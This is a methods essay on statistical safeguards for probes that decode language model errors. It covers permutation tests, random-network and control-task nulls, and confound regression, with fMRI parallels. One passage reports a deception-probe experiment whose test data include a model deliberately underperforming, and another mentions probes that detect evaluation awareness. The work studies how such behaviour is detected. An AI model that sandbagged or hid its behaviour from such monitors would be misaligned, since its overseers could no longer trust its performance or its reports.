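The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, ignores the similarity between layers. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/160, so the best score must reach 0.64. Bennett and colleagues describe the same problem in fMRI, where neighbouring voxels have correlated signals and a Bonferroni correction throws out real effects. Researchers seldom know how many independent tests a search amounts to, but they can find out how high its best score tends to be by chance.

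### Permuting the whole search

A search produces a false positive exactly when its highest score passes the threshold by chance. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, this means that the right threshold comes from the distribution of the highest score under the null hypothesis. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) introduced many brain-imaging researchers to estimating such distributions by shuffling the data. For a set of probes, the test runs as follows:

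1. Train and test a probe at every layer and position with the real labels, and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels across the questions, using the same shuffle at every layer and position.
3. Repeat the entire search with the shuffled labels, including any tuning, and keep only its best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffled searches whose best score equals or exceeds the real one. Add 1 to this count and divide by 1,000.

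The result is the p-value for the claim that errors are decodable from at least one layer and position. The same shuffles can also be used to test each layer and position individually. Any whose real score beats 95% of the shuffled best scores is significant, with a family-wise error rate of 5%.

Step 2 accounts for the correlation between layers. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the activations but doesn't change the activations, so two nearly identical layers get nearly identical scores in every shuffle, and including both barely raises the best score. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* used the same shuffle at every brain location for this reason. A researcher who shuffled separately at each layer would treat the layers as independent and lose the advantage over Bonferroni.

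Adding 1 in step 5 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 divided by the number of labellings, never zero, as Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. Twenty shuffles are enough to reach 1/21, or 0.048, but a test with so few has little power.

The method assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution if the null hypothesis is true. Scans from one volunteer usually violate this assumption, and several answers to the same question can too. Suppose a dataset has ten answers to each question, and the model usually gets all ten right or all ten wrong. Shuffling the labels one by one breaks up these blocks and underestimates how much results vary by chance. The researcher should instead move each question's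 ten labels together. Winkler and colleagues call such units exchangeability blocks.

In *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity*, researchers also checked permutation tests on data where every positive result must be false. They repeatedly divided normal mice into two arbitrary groups and tested for differences in brain activity, aiming for a family-wise error rate of 0.05. Permutation achieved that rate, while a common method that relies on a formula for smooth random noise had a rate of 0.15 in one version and 0.62 in another. There is no comparable formula for how scores should vary across a model's layers, so permutation is the natural choice for probes.

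The permutation test also takes little compute. The language model has to run only once, since a researcher can store its activations and retrain only the probes, although 160 probes and 999 shuffles still mean about 160,000 training runs. If the training and test questions are separate, the researcher can avoid this retraining by keeping the trained probes, shuffling only the test labels and recomputing the 160 AUROCs, which takes seconds.

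### Picking one layer

Researchers who need one good probe usually use separate validation data to choose its layer, and the choice affects how well the probe works. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to detect wrong answers at each layer of several models. The best layer was consistently somewhere in the middle, but its exact position varied between models and datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, seven rules for choosing the layer gave average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.73 over five question-answering datasets.

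The rule they propose chooses a layer without using the labels. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the activations vary across questions. In their models, this number tends to peak in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. The rule selects the layer at the earlier peak, unless the dimension then rises steadily over the next few layers.

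On question answering, the rule hardly improved on picking the layer with the lowest validation loss. Both methods averaged 0.725 with Llama, and with Mistral the rule averaged 0.853 against 0.846. Its advantage was larger in detecting faulty summaries, where it scored 0.771 against 0.712 with Mistral. Wang and colleagues also present the rule as a way to avoid the computation needed to evaluate every layer, but in their own timings, training and validating a probe at all 32 layers took only about 30 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the rule.

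A better argument for a label-free rule is that it cannot favour a layer whose activations match the labels by chance, so the researcher can test the chosen layer as if it were the only one. This holds only if the researcher also sets the rule's one adjustable number, how many layers ahead it looks, without using the test scores.

Wang and colleagues' results also show that a peak in the layer curve may mean little. They trained linear probes on the layer their rule chose and on the three layers to either side. On TriviaQA, all seven scored between 0.847 and 0.856. On PsiLoQA, the chosen layer scored 0.885, the next one 0.792 and the one after that 0.856. With about 8,000 test answers, a drop of nine points is much too large to be chance in the test set. But neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the information is unlikely to have disappeared at one layer and returned at the next.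 It is more likely that the probe at that layer trained badly. Before claiming that a model represents its errors at a particular layer, a researcher would have to retrain the probes on several samples and check whether the same layer scores highest each time.

### Joining layers together

Instead of choosing a layer, a researcher can concatenate the layers' activations into one long list and train a single probe on it. This produces only one score, so no correction for multiple tests is needed.

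Pooling layers gives a probe many more weights. A linear probe on one layer of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 inputs, while a probe on all 32 layers has 131,072. With 10,000 training questions, the smaller probe could almost never fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, but the larger one nearly always could. If anything, the extra weights lower the score on held-out questions rather than inflate it, because the probe learns noise along with the signal. Researchers limit this overfitting by penalising large weights.

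Concatenating layers has a more serious effect on what the score means. Suppose a model is adding two numbers, and layer 10 carries a rough estimate of the true sum while layer 30 carries the sum the model is about to write. A linear probe on both layers can subtract one from the other and detect that the answer will be too high, even if the model never compares the two. The errors are then decodable from the combined activations even though there may be no error signal anywhere in the model.

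Brain-imaging researchers face the same trade-off when they train one classifier on the whole brain. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* notes that such a classifier can use all the available information, but that it is hard to tell where the information it does use comes from.

### Averaging and attending over tokens

A reply may be hundreds of tokens long, and a probe needs an input of fixed size. The simplest options are to use one token, often the last, or to average each activation over all the tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. In the version that the research group EleutherAI describes, the token at position t has activations h_t and gets the weight

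a_t = exp(q·h_t + ct) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s + cs),

where the sum runs over all tokens s, and the probe's output is Σ_t a_t(v·h_t). Training sets the lists q and v and the number c. If q and c are zero, every token gets the same weight and the probe reads the average. If c is very large, it reads only the last token. EleutherAI's probes can have several such sets of weights, called heads, and add up their outputs.

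The best option depends on the dataset. EleutherAI found that averaging usually beat the last token on one collection of datasets but usually did worse on another. Attention probes mostly came close to whichever was better. Researchers who try all three on their test data and report the best result are searching again, so they should include all three in the permutation test.

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues at first read the last token of each reply. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often kept writing after answering, and repeated or contradicted itself until it reached the 30-token limit. When the researchers read the end of the first sentence instead, the average AUROC for Llama rose from 0.73 to 0.88. For Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, it rose only from 0.85 to 0.87.

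Pooling over a reply also changes which claim a probe can support. A probe that reads activations at the last token of the question can show that they predict an error before the model answers. An average over the reply includes tokens that come after the model has committed to an answer. Their activations reflect the answer's words, length and layout, so the probe may do well by recognising what wrong answers look like.

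A 2026 experiment on deception probes shows how much a result can depend on which tokens are averaged. The experimenter had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters read responses it had not written, and trained probes on its activations for 287 role-playing responses, some honest and some deceptive. The probes were tested on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, some of them from a model that was deliberately underperforming. Averaging the activations over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, meaning the probe usually ranked a deceptive response below an honest one. Averaging over only the last four tokens gave 0.577.

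The experimenter then replaced every response with one fixed sentence that stated the same selected answer. This raised the score for whole responses to 0.428 but lowered the score for the last four tokens to 0.385. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Chance and selective reporting are unlikely explanations, because the experimenter had chosen the four-token window on a different model and fixed the analysis before running this one. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning on which each response's label was based, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of formatting. It also covers only one held-out model. Even so, anyone who had tried only one averaging rule would have drawn a conclusion about deception that the other rule contradicts.

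### Searchlights

Searchlight analysis is the standard way to search a brain for decodable information. The researcher centres a small sphere on a voxel, trains a classifier on all the voxels inside it, and records the score at the central voxel. Repeating this for every voxel produces a map of the brain. The map requires one test per voxel, so it needs the corrections described above. Even a corrected map can mislead, because it shows each score at a single voxel when the classifier used the whole sphere.

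Viswanathan, Cieslak and Grafton show in *On the geometric structure of fMRI searchlight-based information maps* that if a single voxel carries information and the classifier always detects it, every sphere that contains the voxel will count as informative. There are 7 such spheres with a radius of one voxel and 33 with a radius of two, so the researcher can make the region on the map almost five times larger by changing the radius. A pattern that is detectable only from several voxels together makes a smaller mark than a single informative voxel, because fewer spheres contain the whole pattern.

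Besides exaggerating the size of an informative region, a searchlight analysis can mark a cluster as significant when its voxels alone are not enough to decode the information. According to *searchlight analysis interpretation* (2013), a classifier trained only on those voxels may fail because the spheres centred on them also included voxels outside the cluster. A researcher who wants to claim that a region carries the information has to test that region separately.

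If a probe succeeds on activations averaged over a reply, some of the tokens carry information, but most of them may not, and the last one may not. A very large searchlight in fMRI analysis has the same limitation. The layers of a model also overlap, much as neighbouring searchlight spheres do. If a signal added at layer 12 remains in the activations up to layer 32, a probe could find it at 21 layers, but the researcher should count this as one finding.

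*Multivariate spatial feature selection in fMRI* reports that searchlights, which use small windows, can miss widely spread signals, such as those for emotions, and that models of the whole brain or of large regions consistently predict these better. If a language model spreads information about its errors over many tokens, a probe on one token may miss it too.

### The case for pooling

An engineer building a monitor to predict errors may not care where the signal is. If no question in the final test was used to make choices about the probe, a pooled probe's score is a fair estimate of how well it will do on similar questions. Ivanova and colleagues' advice to match the probe to the goal supports this, since they allow any classifier when the question is only whether something can be predicted.

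In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) train a probe on activations from every token at every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, though to detect unsafe requests and sentiment instead of errors. The probe combines the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro used validation data to choose among about 100 configurations per dataset. They measured success by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most toxic prompts and raises few false alarms. On a set of toxic prompts, simple pooling scored 73.5, a light attention mechanism 80.5 and a heavier one 84.5. A published method that uses only the model's output scores reached 77.8.

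These results are useful to a company that wants to filter requests without running a second model, and searching over 100 configurations does no harm when the test data are separate. Meyoyan and Del Corro's explanation of the results is less well supported. They suggest that the improvement comes mainly from where the probe reads rather than from its size, but their comparison changes both, since simple pooling trains about 3,000 parameters and the heavier attention mechanism trains about 35 million.

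A good score on an untouched test set also may not carry over to other kinds of data. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the heavier probe on a different safety dataset and tested it on the same toxic prompts, its score fell from 84.5 to 72.9, and the score for simple pooling fell from 73.5 to 53.3. The engineer's defence therefore holds only for requests like those in the test set, and a monitor will receive other kinds too. A probe that averages over a whole reply also cannot stop the reply before the model has written it.

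### What correction can settle

Maximum-statistic permutation works at least as well for language models as for brain scans. The shuffles take little compute, and the main precaution is to keep related examples together. There is little excuse for omitting it from a study with a few hundred test questions and a best score around 0.6.

The permutation test will rarely change the conclusions of the large error-probing studies. Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 0.85 on 10,000 test questions, where even the best of 160 uninformative probes would seldom exceed 0.52. That score could still be misleading for reasons other than a lucky search, for example if the probe tracks question difficulty or answer length. The permutation test can't rule this out, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with difficulty and length as well as with any error signal.

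A study that names a layer or token as the site of an error signal should report the scores for the whole grid as well as a corrected p-value. It should also retest the chosen site on new questions and check that the site still outperforms its neighbours after retraining. Statistical correction cannot recover a location from a probe trained on concatenated or averaged activations, so locating the signal requires separate probes trained on single layers and tokens. For averaged activations, I would also want to see the result under at least one other averaging rule, since the deception experiment suggests that the choice of rule can reverse a finding.

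## Comparing probes with random networks and control tasks

If a probe predicts errors on new questions, after every correction for searching, then the activations contain information that predicts errors, but the model may not have computed that information. A probe scores an AUROC of 0.5 when its inputs contain no information about the label. A network's activations always contain information about the text it is reading, so a score above 0.5 may reflect only that text.

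Some of that information enters with the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. Suppose a network with random weights is given film reviews. Each word still has its own arbitrary list of numbers, so the average of these lists over a review depends on which words it contains. A linear probe can then learn that reviews containing "dreadful" tend to be negative, although the network has learned nothing about films or feelings. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that its search for interpretable features scored 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on the same architectures with random weights. It attributes the random networks' scores above 0.5 to their layers passing on similarities between embeddings.

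These comparisons matter for error probes because models fail more often on some kinds of question than on others. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. A probe with enough weights and training examples can also learn an association between words and labels that the network never learned.

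### Choosing a null model

Researchers can choose among several null models, which test different explanations of a high score.

| Null model | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels at random across examples | Chance |
| Control task | Gives each word, or other recurring item, a random label of its own | The probe memorised the items |
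| Random weights | Replaces all the network's weights, including the embeddings | The probe learned from the wording of the text |
| Random blocks | Keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the layers above them | The embeddings already carried the information |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Uses a copy of the model saved early in training | Early training was enough |
| Another trained model | Reads the same text with a different model | Any capable reader could have predicted the label |

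Shuffled labels are the easiest of these baselines to beat. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort the evidence a model had received into three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, which is chance level for three classes. The result rules out chance, but a classifier that read only the words might have passed the same test.

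Some controls are weaker than they look. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared its probes, which separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with randomly drawn directions in the activations. The random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer. They had to, because a direction with an AUROC of 0.7 has an opposite with an AUROC of 0.3, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. Only the spread of the scores is informative. (It was small here.)

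Randomly rotating a layer's activations is another control that can fail to test anything. A linear probe computes w·h. If R is the rotation, the weights Rw give exactly the same result on the rotated activations Rh, so a probe retrained with the usual penalty on squared weights gets the same score. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons, because it mixes their activations together.

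### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe contributes by itself. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined

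selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network was about as accurate as the linear probe on parts of speech, but it could have reached its score largely by memorising words. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on parts of speech fell only to 97.2%, while its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

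The control task works only because each word keeps the same random label every time it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes control tasks more loosely as random labels assigned to inputs. If a researcher draws a new label for every example, no probe can beat guessing on held-out data, and selectivity becomes accuracy on the real task minus chance.

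A control task for an error probe needs a different recurring item, such as the person a question is about. A researcher could give each person a random label, shared by all the questions about them, and train a control probe on those labels. The control probe will score well if questions about the same person appear in both the training and test sets, and this would reveal the leakage that inflated scores in Tong and colleagues' data on scientists. If each person appears in only one set, the control probe will score at chance.

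*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes that predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, so the control probe can still use position to predict success. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher testing error probes could likewise shuffle error labels among questions on the same topic.

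*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity. Its probe, which uses a learned prompt to get the labels from the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels. Activations identify the word, and the word determines the label, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

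### A hundred random networks

A random-weight null yields a p-value much as shuffled labels do. The researcher randomises the network's weights B times, repeats the whole probing analysis on each random network, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

Suppose an error probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on 1,000 test questions, half of which the model answered correctly. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.018, so the score is more than 16 standard deviations above 0.5. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on 100 random networks, using the same questions and labels. Their average AUROC is 0.74, and two of them reach 0.80. The p-value is 3/101, or 0.03. The result is still significant, but the probe on the trained network scores only 0.06 higher than the average probe on a random network.

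As with shuffled labels, the number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which no layer can reach with fewer than 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network is a single test, so it doesn't need this correction.

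*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each. For sentiment, the experimenters trained linear probes on BERT's average activations for 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. The gap grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have separated them. The probes' success was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned a representation of sentiment, though the result doesn't show that BERT lacks one.

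In the part-of-speech experiment, which used 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. Their margin was much smaller than their margin over the usual baseline of always guessing the most common tag. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is available from the identity of the word, which random layers preserve.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The experimenters kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the null.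 The random networks all gave similar scores, so a small gain in R² was enough to produce this large figure.

Wu and colleagues' probes for city coordinates explained at least 43% of the variance, and Pythia's embeddings alone gave about the same figure as that minimum. The models and places differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the geographical knowledge was in the embeddings.

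### A null for the model's own errors

An error label depends on which model gave the answer, unlike labels for sentiment, parts of speech or coordinates, which are the same for every network. A researcher who trains a probe on a random network therefore has to decide which model's errors the probe should predict.

The random network's own errors are unsuitable labels for the baseline probe. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) randomised the weights of four models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Their accuracy fell from 64–88% to 12–24%, where guessing gives 20%. On open-ended trivia questions, a random network would produce unrelated tokens, so the probe would have almost no correct answers to distinguish from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the network would be right only by chance, and a trained model's error probe would beat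 this baseline even if it had learned only which topics are hard.

The alternative is to keep the trained model's labels and take only the activations from the random network. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, did this with a BART model they had trained to turn lists of facts into sentences. The model sometimes left something out, such as that a person lived in Turkey. Their probe predicted these omissions from the activations of BART's encoder, the part that reads the facts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on omitted and on mentioned items) was 0.77. With random encoder weights and the same omission labels, balanced accuracy averaged 0.49 over five random networks (standard deviation 0.02).

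They concluded that the probe relied on more than the identity of the words, which a random encoder could also have captured. The gap is about 14 standard deviations, so the result is convincing even though five random networks can't give a p-value below 1/6. However, a score of 0.49 may mean that the probe didn't train properly. Random networks produce activations on a different scale, and a probe with settings tuned for the trained network may fail on them for that reason alone. A fair test requires retuning the probe for each random network.

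With the trained model's labels, the null measures how well a probe can predict that model's failures from the question text alone, after random layers have mixed it. In Orgad and colleagues' study, the probe at the last token of the question had an AUROC of 0.76. If random networks scored 0.74 on the same labels, the wording of the questions would explain nearly all of the probe's performance, while a score of 0.55 would mean that the trained model had added a lot. Their probe at the answer tokens scored 0.85. For that comparison, the random network would also need the trained model's answer as input, so the null would include any failures that can be predicted from the answer's wording.

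Randomising only the layers and keeping the trained embeddings makes the null harder to beat, because the embeddings may already encode whether a name is common or obscure. An error probe that beats this null supports the claim that the model's layers computed something relevant to its failures. A partly trained checkpoint is even harder to beat, provided the researcher keeps the finished model's labels. Using the checkpoint's own errors instead would change both the activations and the labels, making the difference in scores hard to interpret.

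None of these nulls can show that a signal is about the model itself. A trained network could beat its random copies by recognising difficult questions, which any trained network might do. The right null for this claim is a probe on another trained model that reads the same questions, with the first model's errors as labels. *Grounding Probes* (2026), for example, detects answers that a supplied document doesn't support by probing a model that did not write them. It does not compare these probes with probes on the model that wrote the answers, so how much that model's activations would add remains unknown.

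Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own activations on factual questions where two models differed. They trained their probes on all the training questions. If they had trained only on those where the models differed, the two models' labels would have been exact opposites, and a probe on the other model could have succeeded by predicting that model's result and reversing it. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the advantage in AUROC was at most 0.034 averaged over layers and at most 0.081 at the best layer. It was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it comes from the model's attempts to recall the fact. A peer of similar or greater ability is therefore a far stricter null than a random network.

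### Resting brains as null data

Brain-imaging researchers also run their analyses on data in which any finding must be false. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson used scans of resting volunteers. The researchers invented a schedule of tasks that nobody had performed, analysed random groups of volunteers as if they had followed it, and counted how often the software found significant activity. They ran about 3 million group analyses with three widely used software packages. A valid method would have found significant activity in 5% of the analyses, which is a family-wise error rate of 5%.

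Methods that test each voxel separately stayed below that rate, but methods that test the size of a cluster of active voxels often exceeded it. The NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), by Nichols, puts the error rate at 50% or more when a voxel needed only p < 0.01 to count towards a cluster. With a threshold of 0.001, the error rate was much lower but still almost always above 5%. The formulas used in these cluster tests assumed that the correlation between voxels falls off quickly with distance. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so noise produces larger clusters than expected. Permutation tests, which don't need this assumption, mostly had error rates close to 5%.

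A published reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that the failure occurs only with the lower threshold and that theory predicts it. This mostly fits the results, though it plays down the smaller excess at 0.001. Nichols also corrected the impression that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. He estimated that about 3,500 had used the worst threshold and about 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests.

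Critics objected that the brain is still active at rest, so an invented schedule shared by all volunteers might coincide with something that really occurs in every scan. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, gave each volunteer a different schedule and found that the error rates did not fall. But they also found traces of physiological noise, from sources such as breathing and heartbeat, that made even some permutation tests fail. For scans from one site, they reached a 5% error rate only after training noise-removal software on that site's own data.

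Analyzing a real brain scan with an invented task schedule is like probing a trained model's activations with shuffled labels. In both cases the system is intact but the labels are meaningless, so the test can check whether the statistics are sound, but not whether the brain or the model computed the information. Comparing a trained model with a random-weight network can help with the second question, but nobody can make a human brain with normal anatomy and random connections for the same comparison.

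### Is a random network the right comparison?

One objection is that beating a random network proves very little. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, objects that many brain studies test a new idea against a "strawman" null that omits known facts. In his example, the claim that the brain resembles the universe would pass a test against a null without the known structure of neural circuits, because that structure already produces the resemblance. He estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks have made this mistake, and he recommends building existing knowledge into the null. For error probes, the existing knowledge is that hard questions produce errors.

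Comparison with a random network can also hide information that a model does have, because two networks can reach similar accuracy for different reasons. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo's second trained layer and from randomly weighted layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. Accuracy was almost the same, at 96.6% for the trained layer and 96.3% for the random layers, but selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6 respectively. The probe on the random layers had relied more on recognising individual words, and the trained layer had replaced some of this word-level information with grammatical information.

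*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) adds that a random network can still preserve the structure of its input. It found that automatic ratings of how interpretable a network's features are can be surprisingly similar for trained and random networks. The simpler explanation is that these ratings respond largely to structure in the text, though the result could also mean that random networks are a poor null.

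*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that its test is easy to pass. It argues that full randomisation is one null among many, and that researchers should state which null they used, what it rules out, and how much the trained model gains over it. It says the same applies to engineers who care only whether a method is useful, since a benchmark without a null can also produce false findings. The null also helps engineers who build error monitors. If a probe on a random network predicts failures as well as a probe on the trained model, they can probably get the same warnings from a simple classifier that reads the question.

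A probe's gain over a null is an estimate with its own error. *Excess Separability* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. It subtracts a baseline from the probe's accuracy and tests the difference against shuffled labels. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when the test treated the baseline as exact, and 0.0745 when it accounted for the baseline's variation. A study that reports selectivity or a gain over random networks should give an interval for the difference.

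This safeguard is easier to apply to language models than to brains, and it can test more. Passing 10,000 questions of 30 tokens each through 100 random copies of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which one modern data-centre GPU can do in less than an hour. Training the probes takes extra time, but far fewer than 100 networks can be enough. Partly trained checkpoints are harder to get, because few developers release them. Researchers need at least the random-network comparison, with the trained model's labels, to claim that errors are decodable because of something the model learned. They also need a comparison with another trained model to claim that the model represents its own unreliability.

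## Question difficulty, answer text and output confidence as rival explanations

A probe that does better on the trained model than on every random network has detected something the trained model computes, but this may only be a variable that correlates with errors. Question difficulty, the form of the answer and output confidence all correlate with errors, and a developer can observe or estimate them without a probe. An error probe that detects only these variables adds no information, however high its AUROC.

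### Reaction time in the scanner

Brain-imaging researchers had the same problem with reaction time, which tends to be longer on harder trials. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that this method is more vulnerable to such confounds than the older analysis of average activity, because it discards the direction of an effect.

*fMRI*, Neuroskeptic's blog post about their study, gives the example of volunteers who imagine apples in one condition and bananas in another. Some find apples harder to imagine, and others find bananas harder. A brain area whose activity rises with effort will respond more to apples in the first group and more to bananas in the second. The older analysis subtracts the response to one fruit from the response to the other in each volunteer and averages the results, so a difference of +1 in one volunteer cancels a difference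 of −1 in another. MVPA averages classification accuracies instead. If effort lets a classifier tell the two fruits apart with 70% accuracy in both volunteers, the average is 70%, and the researcher may conclude that the area represents fruit.

Todd and colleagues scanned volunteers applying different rules for responding to a stimulus. MVPA decoded the rule from prefrontal regions where the older analysis found nothing. The rules were equally hard on average, but individual volunteers were faster with one rule than the other, and when the researchers controlled for reaction time, the MVPA result disappeared. They accept that activity in a region predicts the rule, and object only to the claim that the region represents it. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), however, found in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding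 in their own data.

Probing studies also lose the direction of an effect when they train a separate probe for each model and dataset and then average the AUROCs. If wrong answers are longer than right ones in one dataset and shorter in another, both probes can use length, and the average will hide the reversal. Testing a probe on the other dataset would expose it, because the length cue would push the AUROC below 0.5. Reversed cues may be one reason why Orgad and colleagues' probe lost most of its advantage when tested on a different dataset.

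Researchers who probe for errors also cannot choose which questions the model will get wrong, so the error label is correlated with question difficulty from the start. An fMRI experimenter, by contrast, decides which rule a volunteer applies on each trial and can spread the rules evenly over easy and hard stimuli.

### Easy and hard questions

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. A probe detects only whether a question is easy or hard, and gives every easy question the same high score and every hard question the same low score.

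The model gets 450 easy and 150 hard questions right, and 50 easy and 350 hard questions wrong. That makes 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer:

- In 450 × 350 = 157,500 pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question. The probe ranks these correctly.
- In 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs it is the other way round, and the probe ranks them incorrectly.
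- In the other 75,000 pairs both questions are of the same type. The probe's scores are tied, and each tie counts as half.

The AUROC is (157,500 + 37,500)/240,000, or 0.81. Within each type it is exactly 0.5, so the probe does no better than chance at identifying which easy questions the model will get wrong.

Suppose a second probe also ranks every easy question above every hard one, but has some information about individual answers and ranks 60% of the same-type pairs correctly. Its overall AUROC is (157,500 + 45,000)/240,000, or 0.84. This is only 0.03 higher than the first probe's, although the second has information that the first lacks. Reporting the AUROC within each type, which is 0.5 for the first probe and 0.6 for the second, shows the difference much better and uses every question.

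In real datasets, some "easy" questions will be harder than others, so a within-type AUROC of 0.6 could still reflect differences in difficulty that the two categories miss.

### Matching and regression

Neuroscientists usually deal with a known confound in one of two ways. In a matched or counterbalanced design, the experimenter chooses the stimuli so that the confound doesn't differ between conditions, for example by using pictures of faces and houses that are equally bright. In confound regression, the researcher estimates how much of each voxel's signal the confound explains and subtracts that part. For an error probe, let h_j be one activation and c the confound, such as a measure of difficulty. The researcher fits

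h_j = α_j + β_j c + ε

by least squares and trains the probe on the remainder, h_j − α_j − β_j c. With several confounds, the coefficients are (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀh_j, where C has one row per question, one column per confound and a column of ones.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that common versions of both methods can fail. They used 217 structural brain scans to tell women from men, and wanted the classifier to rely on local differences rather than overall brain size. Size was a strong confound because men's brains are larger on average, and size alone predicted sex with a score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5.

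They first tried matching after the fact, by dropping volunteers until brain size was almost uncorrelated with sex, which left 117 people for one of their two kinds of scan. The classifier's performance should have fallen, but it rose in many of the analyses. They reproduced the effect in simulated data, and in a case chosen to show it clearly, accuracy rose from 59% to 80%. The classifier misclassified 75% of the dropped cases but only 20% of the kept ones. They concluded that matching by deletion tends to remove the cases that are hardest to classify.

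Confound regression failed in the opposite direction. Fitting the regression to all the scans before splitting them into training and test sets often pushed accuracy below chance. If the confound is nearly identical to the label, the regression leaves each voxel with almost no correlation with the label over the whole dataset. A voxel that happens to correlate positively with the label in the training set must then correlate negatively in the test set, so the classifier learns a relationship that is reversed in the test set. In simulated data with 1,000 features, no signal and a confound that matched the label perfectly, accuracy was 0%.

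The solution is to estimate α and β from the training data alone in each round of cross-validation, and to use those estimates to subtract α + βc from both the training and test data. With this change, Snoek and colleagues' classifier scored at chance on data with no signal and above chance on the real scans, though lower than without the correction. Some recent fMRI studies use this procedure, including *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*.

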